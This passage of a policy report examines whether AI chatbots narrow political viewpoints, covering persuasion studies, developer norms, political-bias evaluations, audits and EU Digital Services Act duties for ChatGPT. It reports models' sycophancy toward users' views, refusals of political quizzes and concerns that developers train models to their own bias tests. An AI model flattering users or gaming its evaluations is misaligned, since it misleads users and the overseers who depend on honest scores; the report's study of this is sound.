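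In a second session two weeks later, with 350 people, the fall in hostility among those who had defended their own view had disappeared. But this session used new topics, so it cannot show whether people still felt warmer towards opponents on the original issue. The devil's advocates' general tendency to see other people's perspectives rose slightly between the sessions. Zhu and colleagues treat this rise as a lead for further research, and the essay group they compared it with had ten people.

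Opinions moved in this experiment but not in Kim and colleagues', perhaps because people argued for longer and had to answer objections. An answer engine should therefore supply the opposing case itself. An optional button offering the best argument against the user's view would do this without a staged debate. A follow-up question such as "what would a landlord say to that?" takes more effort from the user, and its effect is less clear. Tarvirdians and colleagues asked everyone the same five questions about each opinion, so their experiment cannot show whether the questions helped.

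### Less flattery and less memory

Training against sycophancy means rewarding a model for giving the same facts and conclusions whatever opinion the user expresses. Anthropic uses both system prompts and training that rewards neutral answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that OpenAI has tested whether ChatGPT expresses political opinions, amplifies a user's emotional language or covers only one side. These tests measure what the model writes, so they provide evidence about what users are exposed to but not about their attitudes.

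If training chatbots to be less sycophantic fails, the most likely reason is that it removes the compliments but leaves the one-sided facts, which caused the polarisation in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. A better training target would be the content of the answer, so that a tenant and a landlord who ask about rents get the same studies.

A company could also limit the chatbot's memory, either by not storing users' political opinions or by withholding them from the model when a question is contested. An auditor could check this by asking the same question from accounts with different histories and comparing the answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that models shift towards a user's stated ideology, so removing that information should reduce the shift. This is an inference from how models behave, and it doesn't show how much users' opinions would change.

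A ban on storing opinions would also not stop a chatbot from inferring them. It could guess a user's view on rent control from a profile that records only "owns three flats", and the wording of the question may make that guess easier. Some users will want personalisation, for instance when they ask which candidate best fits their priorities.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that objectivity is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. A model should therefore give the case against rent control when a user asks for it, but should not change its account of the facts because a user sounds like a landlord. Under the Spec, models should also avoid sycophancy. According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, under an earlier version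 models should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum and should not help with targeted manipulation of political views.

OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise doesn't cover other companies that build on its models, which can explicitly instruct a model to take a point of view. The Model Spec doesn't cover memory either, because it describes the model and not the whole product. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, which is usually up to three months ahead of their actual behaviour.

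Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) tells the company's model, Claude, to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of promoting its own views. The stated reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its opinions could make everyone's views more alike. The document also rules out empty validation. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness" in training, which means treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement.

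The constitution also forbids giving vague answers to avoid controversy. If the evidence shows that a particular rent cap reduced building, Claude should say so plainly and present competing views only on whether the cap was worth it. In practice, the line between factual findings and value judgments is hard to draw, and two careful developers could draw it differently.

Both companies write these norms themselves. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, but says that these did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

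### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no wording of such norms can make a model truly neutral, because a moderate position is still a position and silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. The training text and the people who rate answers also add their own leanings. But neutrality can be a matter of degree, so they propose eight ways to approximate it and judge each on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency (people's control over what they get).

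| Technique | What happens | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user agency |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts but no answer | Clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out all reasonable positions | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It gives a slanted answer and labels it | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | User agency |
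| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's politics | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The company discloses the system's lean | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different leans compete | Safety, clarity |

These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but they show where the options conflict. Only reasonable pluralism and neutrality through diversity offer both fairness and user agency, but both lack clarity because people have to make sense of several conflicting accounts. Uniform neutrality lacks the fewest of these qualities, but it guarantees only consistency, so a model that gave every user the same one-sided answer about rent control would satisfy it. Reflective neutrality is close to sycophancy.

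A company can combine techniques, for example by giving everyone the same answer that includes several positions. Fisher and colleagues suggest matching the technique to the type of question, so that a model answers "where can I vote?" directly but sets out several views on a disputed policy. In their test, GPT-4o gave several positions in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21%. GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and a human check of a small sample found 75% agreement with its labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views in 69% of its answers on universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer. Companies have since replaced all these models.

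### Would people keep using them?

The main experiments recorded what people thought of a design straight after using it, but not whether they came back. On that evidence, broader answers have the best prospects of continued use. People found them as useful as narrow ones, and 84% of the 101 people Leung and Urminsky asked said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button. But interest in a hypothetical button is weak evidence that people would use it, and someone who wants support for a view on abortion may be less patient with a balanced answer than someone reading about caffeine.

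Conversations that challenge people seem harder to sustain. Kim and colleagues' participants were most satisfied with the ally who agreed with them, and every other chatbot made them less willing to have more such discussions. Zhu and colleagues paid participants about $24 an hour, but 34% did not return for the second session. Tarvirdians and colleagues asked unpaid participants for 25 written answers, and 63 of 79 finished, though the participants had been recruited through personal networks. Designs like these may suit classrooms better than search pages.

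A company could settle much of this by running a test with its own users. It could make broader answers the default for a randomly chosen group, let anyone switch back, and count how many had done so after three months.

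## Can users be told where a model leans?

*Model lean* is a consistent tilt of a model's answers towards one political side. A company or an outside auditor can tell users how a model did on one test of lean, but nobody yet has a figure that holds for every way of asking a question. In November 2025, one test found Anthropic's best model even-handed 95% of the time. In June 2026, another found that a later Anthropic model gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers. Both results may be accurate, because the tests used different tasks. A label based on either test would share that test's weaknesses.

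### Giving a model a questionnaire

Researchers first measured models' lean with questionnaires written for people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls with those of 60 groups in the population. The models differed from the general public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change, and some models trained on human feedback leaned left. The method has a clear baseline because real people answered the same questions, but companies long ago replaced the models tested.

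A model may not have a stable answer to a multiple-choice question. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues showed this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), using an online quiz that places people on a political map. Models answered differently when they no longer had to pick one of the options, and their answers changed again when the questions were open-ended. Their answers also depended on how the researchers made them pick and how the statements were worded. So a model that ticks "agree" beside a statement in favour of rent control might still set out both sides when a tenant asks about it.

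Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots in which Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes. A refusal leaves the researcher without a score, but the model could still lean politically when it discusses the same subject in conversation.

Quizzes also measure a model's lean relative to one country's politics. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports a test of models including ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Qwen on statements from Danish candidate tests, which match voters with politicians. The researchers mapped the statements along two political dimensions, so a single left-right label would have left out one of them. An American label would also mean little to a Danish voter. Support for public health insurance places an American clearly on the left, but it hardly distinguishes Danish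 parties.

### Ratings by people of both parties

Another method is to ask people how slanted an answer seems. Westwood and colleagues did this in a 2025 study, which Harrison (2025) describes for Stanford's business school. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in the models' answers on contentious topics. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of bias, because Sharma and colleagues found that people often miss a slant that suits them.

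According to Harrison, many models can take a more neutral stance when prompted, and more users trust the result. But ratings of slant depend on where the rater thinks the centre is. An accurate summary of the evidence on rents will look slanted to someone who disputes that evidence. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland answer may also pass for a neutral one.

### One paired-prompt test, step by step

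In a paired-prompt test, the tester asks a model for the same kind of help from two opposing sides and compares the answers, so the test doesn't need a political centre. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a version with 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which documents the test, the tasks represent common ways people might ask Claude for help.

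eWeek's *Anthropic* gives a pair about the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. One prompt asks the model to argue that the law strengthens healthcare, and the other that it weakens healthcare. The tester sends each prompt separately, so the model cannot adjust one answer to match the other. Suppose the first answer contains three detailed paragraphs with figures on insurance coverage. The second contains four bullet points about premiums and a remark that many experts disagree.

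A second model, the *grader*, then reads both answers and applies three criteria:

| Criterion | What the grader looks for | Result for this invented pair |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | Similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence | Fails, because one side got a much fuller case |
| Opposing perspectives | Caveats or arguments from the other side | Only the second answer has any |
| Refusals | Whether the model declined to help | None |

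The tester repeats this for every pair and averages the results. An even-handedness score of 95% means roughly that 95 pairs in 100 passed.

If the second answer had also contained three detailed paragraphs and no caveat, the pair would have passed on even-handedness, but each user would still have read a one-sided case. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% on even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its answers. A chatbot could therefore score very well by helping tenants and landlords equally to argue for what they already believe, and their views could still move further apart. The prompts often ask for one side, so models leave out the other partly because they are doing what was asked.

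The score also doesn't show which way a model leans. A pair fails whichever side gets the weaker answer, so a model that always favours the left can have the same score as one that favours each side half the time. To tell users the direction, the company would also have to publish which side did better in the pairs that failed.

### How the companies score themselves

OpenAI's test measures how a model responds to politically loaded questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each. On immigration, they range from an angry liberal question about "border militarization", through a neutral one about what the border is for, to an angry conservative question about an invasion. A GPT-5 model then marks each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

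- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

On OpenAI's measure of political bias, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and an older reasoning model, o3, scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. They stayed close to objective on neutral or mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions reduced models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Users would struggle to interpret a score of 0.1, though, because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. A single average also combines political lean with other faults, such as refusing questions from both sides, which would raise the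 score without favouring either.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate among political responses would be higher, because most responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 5.75% of American conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, OpenAI's upper limit would be about one in 575 political responses. That is still very low, but it depends on what the grader counts as bias.

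Anthropic ran its paired prompts on six models in November 2025. The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic treats the top four as about equal. Its comparison with GPT-5 is harder to interpret, because the Claude models had their usual system prompt and GPT-5 had none. ChatGPT users normally get the model with OpenAI's system prompt.

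The latest scores are higher. A *system card* is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. If each pair counts once, failures fell from about 69 to about 23, a larger drop than chance would explain. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

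But the gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous political stories and requests that the model try to persuade the user, so somebody who asks a plain question about rent control may see no difference. With the system prompt that Anthropic's consumer app uses, Fable 5.1 was about as even-handed as other recent Claude models, although it acknowledged opposing perspectives more often than any of them.

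Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. By October the even-handedness score for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 was 99%, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site found no statement of how many pairs were used, who or what graded them, or the margin of error. With scores this close to the maximum, the test can hardly distinguish one new model from another.

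### Can a company's own model be the judge?

In both tests, the company wrote the questions, set the marking scheme and used its own model as the grader. Crude favouritism doesn't seem to be the problem, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher marks than itself. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of the same pairs, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time.

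Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise, which Anthropic takes as a sign that models are more consistent. Models are more consistent, but two models trained on similar text can consistently make the same mistakes. Some of the disagreement among people may reflect real differences over what counts as fair.

The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree. Claude failed such pairs because one side had received no real help. Claude's grading seems closer to the test's purpose. But a model's score could change considerably with another company's grader, even with the same instructions.

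A developer can also train a model to do well on its own test. OpenAI writes that it built its evaluation to "test and train" its models. This training may well make answers fairer, but it also makes the score a weaker guide to how the model answers questions outside the test. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat or change the test, but any developer can also train a model on those prompts.

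Neither main test covers much of what an answer engine does. OpenAI excluded web search from its test because retrieval and source selection are separate systems. Anthropic's test scores a single answer to a short prompt, mostly on American politics, and weights every topic equally. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes a test of search using over 600 prompts about the midterms, but it measured whether Claude searched the web, not which side's pages it found. A model that gives balanced answers from memory could still write a slanted answer about rents if most of the pages it retrieved came from landlords' associations.

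### What an outside comparison found

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results. The table shows these results beside Anthropic's scores from seven months earlier, with Claude represented by the higher-scoring of its two models.

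| Company | Even-handed pairs, Anthropic's test | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, *Post* test |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Gab | – | 50% (Arya) |
| DeepSeek | – | 70% (V4 Pro) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4) | – |

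The four companies in both tests rank in the same order, but the gaps between them differ greatly. Google and Anthropic are two points apart in one column and 36 in the other. A model can write equally good essays for two opposing sides on request, yet answer a plain question from only one side. The *Post*'s test is probably closer to what people want to know when they ask whether a chatbot leans.

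The test was also small. The percentages are consistent with 30 questions per chatbot, in which case the gap between Claude and Grok would be one answer. The Decoder points out that counting arguments as left or right is also problematic, because some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. That objection doesn't apply to every question. On the death penalty, for example, supporters and opponents disagree mainly about values. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against it, although most Americans have supported it for decades.

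OpenAI's results are hard to reconcile with the *Post*'s 80%. One of the five faults OpenAI tests for is covering only one side, which is roughly what the *Post* counted. The *Post* tested a newer model and chose controversial questions, which are rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's score also averages how serious the bias is, so an answer that politely omits the conservative case may raise it only slightly.

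A chatbot's branding or overall lean may be a poor guide to how it answers on a particular topic. Grok gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones overall, but took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, in line with Elon Musk's public stance. Gab markets Arya as a model built on conservative principles, but half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan researcher, as saying that companies' choices can also introduce biases beyond party politics, which a left-right score would miss.

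### Scores and system prompts

Few users are likely to see a score in a system card. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is over 200 pages long and covers political bias in about three, and people rarely open even the sources beneath an AI summary. Journalists, rival companies and large customers can use the scores, but only with care. Anthropic notes that routine updates to the test have changed the results for older models, so readers can't directly compare scores from different cards.

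Anthropic also publishes the system prompt for its consumer app, which tells Claude to treat opposing viewpoints even-handedly. This is useful because the company has found that system prompts can substantially change a model's answers. However, the prompt shows what the company intends, and the model may not comply. It also doesn't show what the model learned in training. If Grok's published instructions didn't mention trans rights, for example, its unusual answers on that topic would have to come from something else.

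A published prompt also covers only one product. Businesses that build on Claude through the developer interface can instruct it to adopt their own political perspective, within Anthropic's usage policy. Their customers would need to see those instructions too, and a user who had read only Anthropic's prompt might trust such a product too much.

### A notice beside the answer

A notice next to the answer would reach far more people. Chatbots already carry a line warning that they can make mistakes, and a company could add that its model tends to favour one side on a given topic. This could weaken the model's influence, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that participants were less persuaded by ChatGPT when they saw it as biased.

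But ChatGPT was correcting misconceptions in that experiment, and a notice on every political answer could also make people doubt accurate information. A tenant who saw the notice would have as much reason to doubt a correct figure for average rents as a one-sided argument for rent caps.

Telling users which way a model leans doesn't give them the missing arguments either. A notice such as "this answer leaves out the main argument about new building", with a link to that argument, would be more useful but harder to produce, since the company would have to check each answer. If it could do that reliably, it might as well put the argument in the answer.

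General labels such as "leans left" could also encourage selective exposure by helping people pick a chatbot that agrees with them. A company could measure how often this happens by showing the labels to a randomly chosen group of users and recording which chatbot they used afterwards.

### Labels on the sources

Labelling the sources a chatbot cites avoids the need to measure the model's own lean. Since May 2026, NewsGuard's browser extension has displayed its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The extension costs $4.95 a month, according to Novaknown. The chatbots don't show the ratings without it, so only people who pay for the extension see them, and those people probably check their sources more than most.

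In NewsGuard's audit of election answers, chatbots cited The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator, whose names suggest local newspapers. American Independent Media is behind the first, and One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, is behind the second. Labels could correct this failure by giving the publisher's name and political ties, which readers could not guess. A reliability score alone would not reveal those ties, because a site can be accurate or careless whatever its politics.

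Evidence from before chatbots suggests that source labels have modest effects. Aslett and colleagues (2022) gave a random group of Americans NewsGuard's labels in their search results and social media feeds. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much news people read from unreliable sites, and the labels did not reduce belief in false claims about COVID-19. There were signs of improvement among the people who had read the most news from unreliable sites. Labels might have even less effect in a chatbot, because readers often finish the answer before they reach its sources. Labels also can't show which sources the system ignored.

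### Independent audits

Outside auditors aren't judging their own products, though some, such as NewsGuard, have products to sell. They also choose different questions from the companies. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure is a poor guide to political lean because an unslanted answer with a wrong date would count as a failure.

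Small audits are cheap but imprecise. The Stochastic Parrot ran 36 mirror-image pairs through Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, using a grader from outside Anthropic. The two models passed 34 to 36 of them. Passing 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%, and even a perfect result is compatible with 90%, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's 99% figure. When the site repeated some pairs, it found stronger evidence of unequal treatment by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than by Claude, for which it retested only one pair.

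An audit that users could rely on would combine the approaches. The auditor would ask plain questions as well as paired ones, leave web search on, and publish the direction of the lean for each topic with a margin of error. People from different political camps would check a sample of the automated grades. The *Post* has already published its code, which makes its comparison easier to repeat. American procurement policy and EU audit rules affect how much companies have to disclose, but much of this work needs only access to the public chatbots. The auditor would have to repeat the audit with each major release, since a user of GPT-6.2 can learn very little from a result for GPT-5.

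## What does European law already require?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, requires the largest search engines and platforms to identify and reduce risks that their services create, including risks to media pluralism and elections. Google Search and Microsoft's Bing have been in this group since April 2023. ChatGPT joined them on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI's new duties start in January 2027. European law does not, however, require answer engines to give diverse answers.

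### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them. OpenAI declared an average of 159.1 million users for ChatGPT's search function, up from 120.4 million six months earlier. Search Engine Journal dates the newer figure to the six months ending in March 2026. PYMNTS reports that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed these figures exclude people who use ChatGPT only for other things.

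The Commission has designated only two other very large online search engines (VLOSEs). PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that Google Search declared 364 million users and Bing 119 million. Claude, Perplexity and Google's separate Gemini app are not on the list, so these duties do not apply to them, however one-sided their answers may be.

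Lawyers disagreed for years about whether a service that writes answers can be a search engine. The DSA's definition, which Pinsent Masons quotes, covers "an intermediary service" that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format", which includes a written paragraph. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, add that people can make ChatGPT their browser's default search engine, and that publishers can keep pages out of its results much as they can with Google. They also cite a recital (an explanatory passage) in the EU's AI Act, which anticipates a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into a single output.

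It is harder to show that ChatGPT is an "intermediary", because intermediaries transmit or store other people's material, whereas ChatGPT writes its own text. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores what its users type, and Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues something similar. This seems a little strained, since almost every online service does the same. But the DSA doesn't specify what kind of intermediary Google Search is either, and nobody doubts that it is covered. *Searching for Answers* noted in February 2026 that no court had yet applied the definition to generative AI.

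The Commission settled the question for now by calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web, as Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source had given the simpler reason that ChatGPT can send people to a website if they ask. The source thought the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok.

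The EU could instead have classified ChatGPT as a platform, like Reddit. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that this would have helped OpenAI, because platform law protects companies from liability for material their users upload. A model's answers might then have counted as someone else's content.

### When ChatGPT answers without searching

Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 figure that ChatGPT searched the web for 46% of queries, so more than half of its answers could fall outside the designation if only search counts. In an election example from The Next Web, a request for the names of local candidates should be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. That would be odd, because the conversation seems more likely to influence a vote.

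There are two arguments for covering both answers based on a web search and answers based only on the model's training. Lorente and Gardhouse suggest that a model answering from its training on web data does the same job as a search engine. This stretches the definition of a search engine, since the model does not search any websites to produce such an answer. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, rely instead on the wording of the risk duty, which extends to a service's "related systems" and so could include the chat function. Their argument looks stronger, because the same product gives both kinds of answer and usually selects between them automatically.

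A narrower reading has a precedent, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. They think the ChatGPT decision does not separate the product's functions, but the Commission had not published the full text when The Next Web wrote about it in early September. If the narrower reading prevails, OpenAI could move answers outside the law's scope by having ChatGPT search less often, which would also leave users with fewer sources to check.

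### What the articles require

The table summarises the five articles that matter most for diversity. It follows the text that the Council of the EU (2022) published before the law was signed, except for Article 38, where it follows the later wording in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, which includes search engines.

| Article | What the company must do | Possible effect on answers |
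|---|---|---|
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching features likely to affect them critically | OpenAI has to consider media pluralism, civic discourse and elections |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | It may have to change the product's design, algorithms or interface |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | An outsider checks whether it met its duties |
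| 38 | Offer a version of any recommender system that does not profile the user | People could get answers that ignore their stored politics |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers | Outsiders could study how answers vary |

Article 34 treats media pluralism as part of freedom of expression and information (text reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022). Media pluralism is closer to source diversity than to viewpoint diversity, since independent newspapers can all take the same side. The term "civic discourse" better covers the omission of a viewpoint, but the law does not define it. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes Article 34's whole list of risks as broad and ambiguous, and notes a strong consensus that disinformation is one of the main ones. That consensus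 may draw attention away from answers that omit a viewpoint but contain no false statements.

Companies can also treat risk as coming only from bad actors who misuse their services. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, a review of how companies' assessments deal with civic discourse and elections, therefore checks whether each company considers the structure of its service as well as its misuse. This distinction matters a great deal for answer engines, because a summary can leave out a position without anyone misusing the service.

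The law gives companies little guidance on how to carry out the assessment. AlgorithmWatch's *Making sense of the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that Article 34 lists factors to consider, such as the design of algorithms, but sets no procedure. It outlines its own method for assessing risks to media freedom and diversity. Timing the assessment is also difficult for generative AI, which changes quickly through model updates and new features, as Slaughter and May (2026) observe. It isn't clear whether a new model counts as a new feature, although replacing GPT-6 with GPT-6.2 could change every answer about rents.

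The Article 37 auditor must be independent and cannot take a fee that depends on the result. The auditor checks whether OpenAI met its legal duties and gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A company that had carefully assessed the risk of narrow answers and taken sensible steps could therefore pass even if its answers remained fairly narrow. A company that receives recommendations has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. It may decline to follow a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures.

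The public will probably wait some time to see OpenAI's first risk assessment. OpenAI has to finish it by the date its duties begin, but can wait to publish it until three months after receiving the audit report. If the first audit takes a full year, the deadline for publication would fall in spring 2028.

Article 38 addresses the opposite fear, that each user hears their own opinions repeated. It requires an option without profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their interests. In ChatGPT, such an option could switch off stored facts about the user, such as that they are a landlord. The article covers systems that suggest or rank information, and it is unclear whether writing an answer counts as either.

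Even if it applies, the effect is likely to be modest. Users would have to choose the option, many chatbots already let people turn memory off, and a loaded question could still slant the answer.

OpenAI is also exempt from a disclosure rule that applies to platforms. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria they use to recommend content, but Freshfields notes that this does not apply to search engines. If ChatGPT regularly drew on economics journals rather than tenants' newsletters, OpenAI would not have to tell users so under that article.

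### A worked case: a missing position on migration

Suppose 20% of voters in one member state want the EU to process asylum claims outside its borders. The position is lawful, and parties campaign on it. An auditor asks ChatGPT 50 neutrally worded questions about migration, 20 times each, with search on. The position appears in 30 of the 1,000 answers.

The finding is relevant to Article 34 mainly because of the risk to civic discourse and elections. If ChatGPT also rarely cites the newspapers that support the position, there is a risk to media pluralism as well. The article requires companies to consider regional and linguistic factors, including those specific to one member state, so OpenAI could not defend itself with an EU-wide average. It would matter, for instance, if the position appeared in most English answers but hardly ever in answers in the country's own language.

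But the gap between 20% and 3% does not in itself break the law, because no article sets a minimum for how often a position must appear. OpenAI breaks the law if it fails to assess the risk diligently, or if it identifies a risk and does not take effective measures against it. The Commission would therefore start with OpenAI's documents on how it assessed and addressed the risk.

The Commission could demand the data it needs to check compliance, and an explanation of how ChatGPT works and how OpenAI tested it. This might include results by language, the system prompt for political questions and the searches that ChatGPT ran before answering. These would help to show whether ChatGPT never found articles supporting offshore processing, or found them but left that position out when it condensed them into an answer.

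If OpenAI had never examined the issue, the Commission would have a fairly simple case. PPC Land reports that the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. If OpenAI had examined the issue and done nothing, the Commission could insist on effective measures under Article 35, whose examples include testing and adapting algorithms and changing the interface to give users more information. OpenAI could run extra searches for opposing positions, or add a link to the main views on a disputed policy. The auditor could then ask the 1,000 questions again.

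The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

The Commission could not write the answer or order OpenAI to give the position a fifth of the space. Under Article 35, companies choose their own measures, as long as these work, and must pay particular attention to the effects on fundamental rights. The Commission can publish guidelines recommending measures after a public consultation, but these would apply to a type of risk rather than to asylum policy specifically.

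It would also have trouble objecting to any single answer. According to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, the EU report stresses that the DSA does not lead to rulings on individual social media posts and warns that too much moderation can itself harm civic discourse. The same reasoning should protect individual chatbot answers, which also vary by chance.

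OpenAI's best defence would probably be to dispute that leaving offshore processing out of ChatGPT's answers causes harm. Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, and the Commission would have to explain what effect the omission has. Users may well have heard of offshore processing from television or a party leaflet. The persuasion experiments show that one-sided facts can move opinions, but they did not test the effect of leaving a position out of an ordinary answer. "Foreseeable" requires less than proof, though, and the Commission's case would be easier to make during an election campaign or on a less familiar issue.

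The auditor had search turned on. If the position were missing only from answers that ChatGPT gave without searching, OpenAI could use the doubt about scope to argue that the designation does not cover those answers.

### Researchers and Google's AI Overviews

An outside researcher could build the migration case with only a ChatGPT account, but could not see what real users ask or what they do afterwards. Article 40 is meant to help with this. A researcher who belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and discloses their funding can apply to a national regulator for data on systemic risks. For OpenAI, the Irish regulator decides. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if releasing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

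Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this route with Google to investigate whether AI Overviews undermine media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites. The question suits Article 40 well because Google has data on how often people click with and without a summary, while outsiders such as Pew Research Center have to rely on volunteers. If the data confirm a large loss of clicks, they would support the argument that summaries could later narrow the range of views by weakening the publishers they depend on. Finding out whether today's summaries leave out any positions would take a second request, for a sample of the summaries themselves.

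A separate rule gives researchers, including those at non-profit groups, access to data that anyone can see on the service. It may be less useful for chatbots than for social networks because ChatGPT's answers, unlike Reddit posts, are normally visible only to the person who asked. Researchers would have to generate their own answers by questioning the chatbot.

Experience so far is discouraging. According to PPC Land, the German regulator had received eight applications for researcher access by the end of 2025, and six had been withdrawn. But the route was still new, and so few applications are weak evidence of how OpenAI will respond.

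### Enforcement so far

ChatGPT's new duties under the Digital Services Act start in January 2027, so OpenAI cannot yet have broken them. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives that month as the deadline for all three services, while PPC Land gives the end of December. The services were designated on 31 August and have four months from the date they receive notice, so the two deadlines are only days apart.

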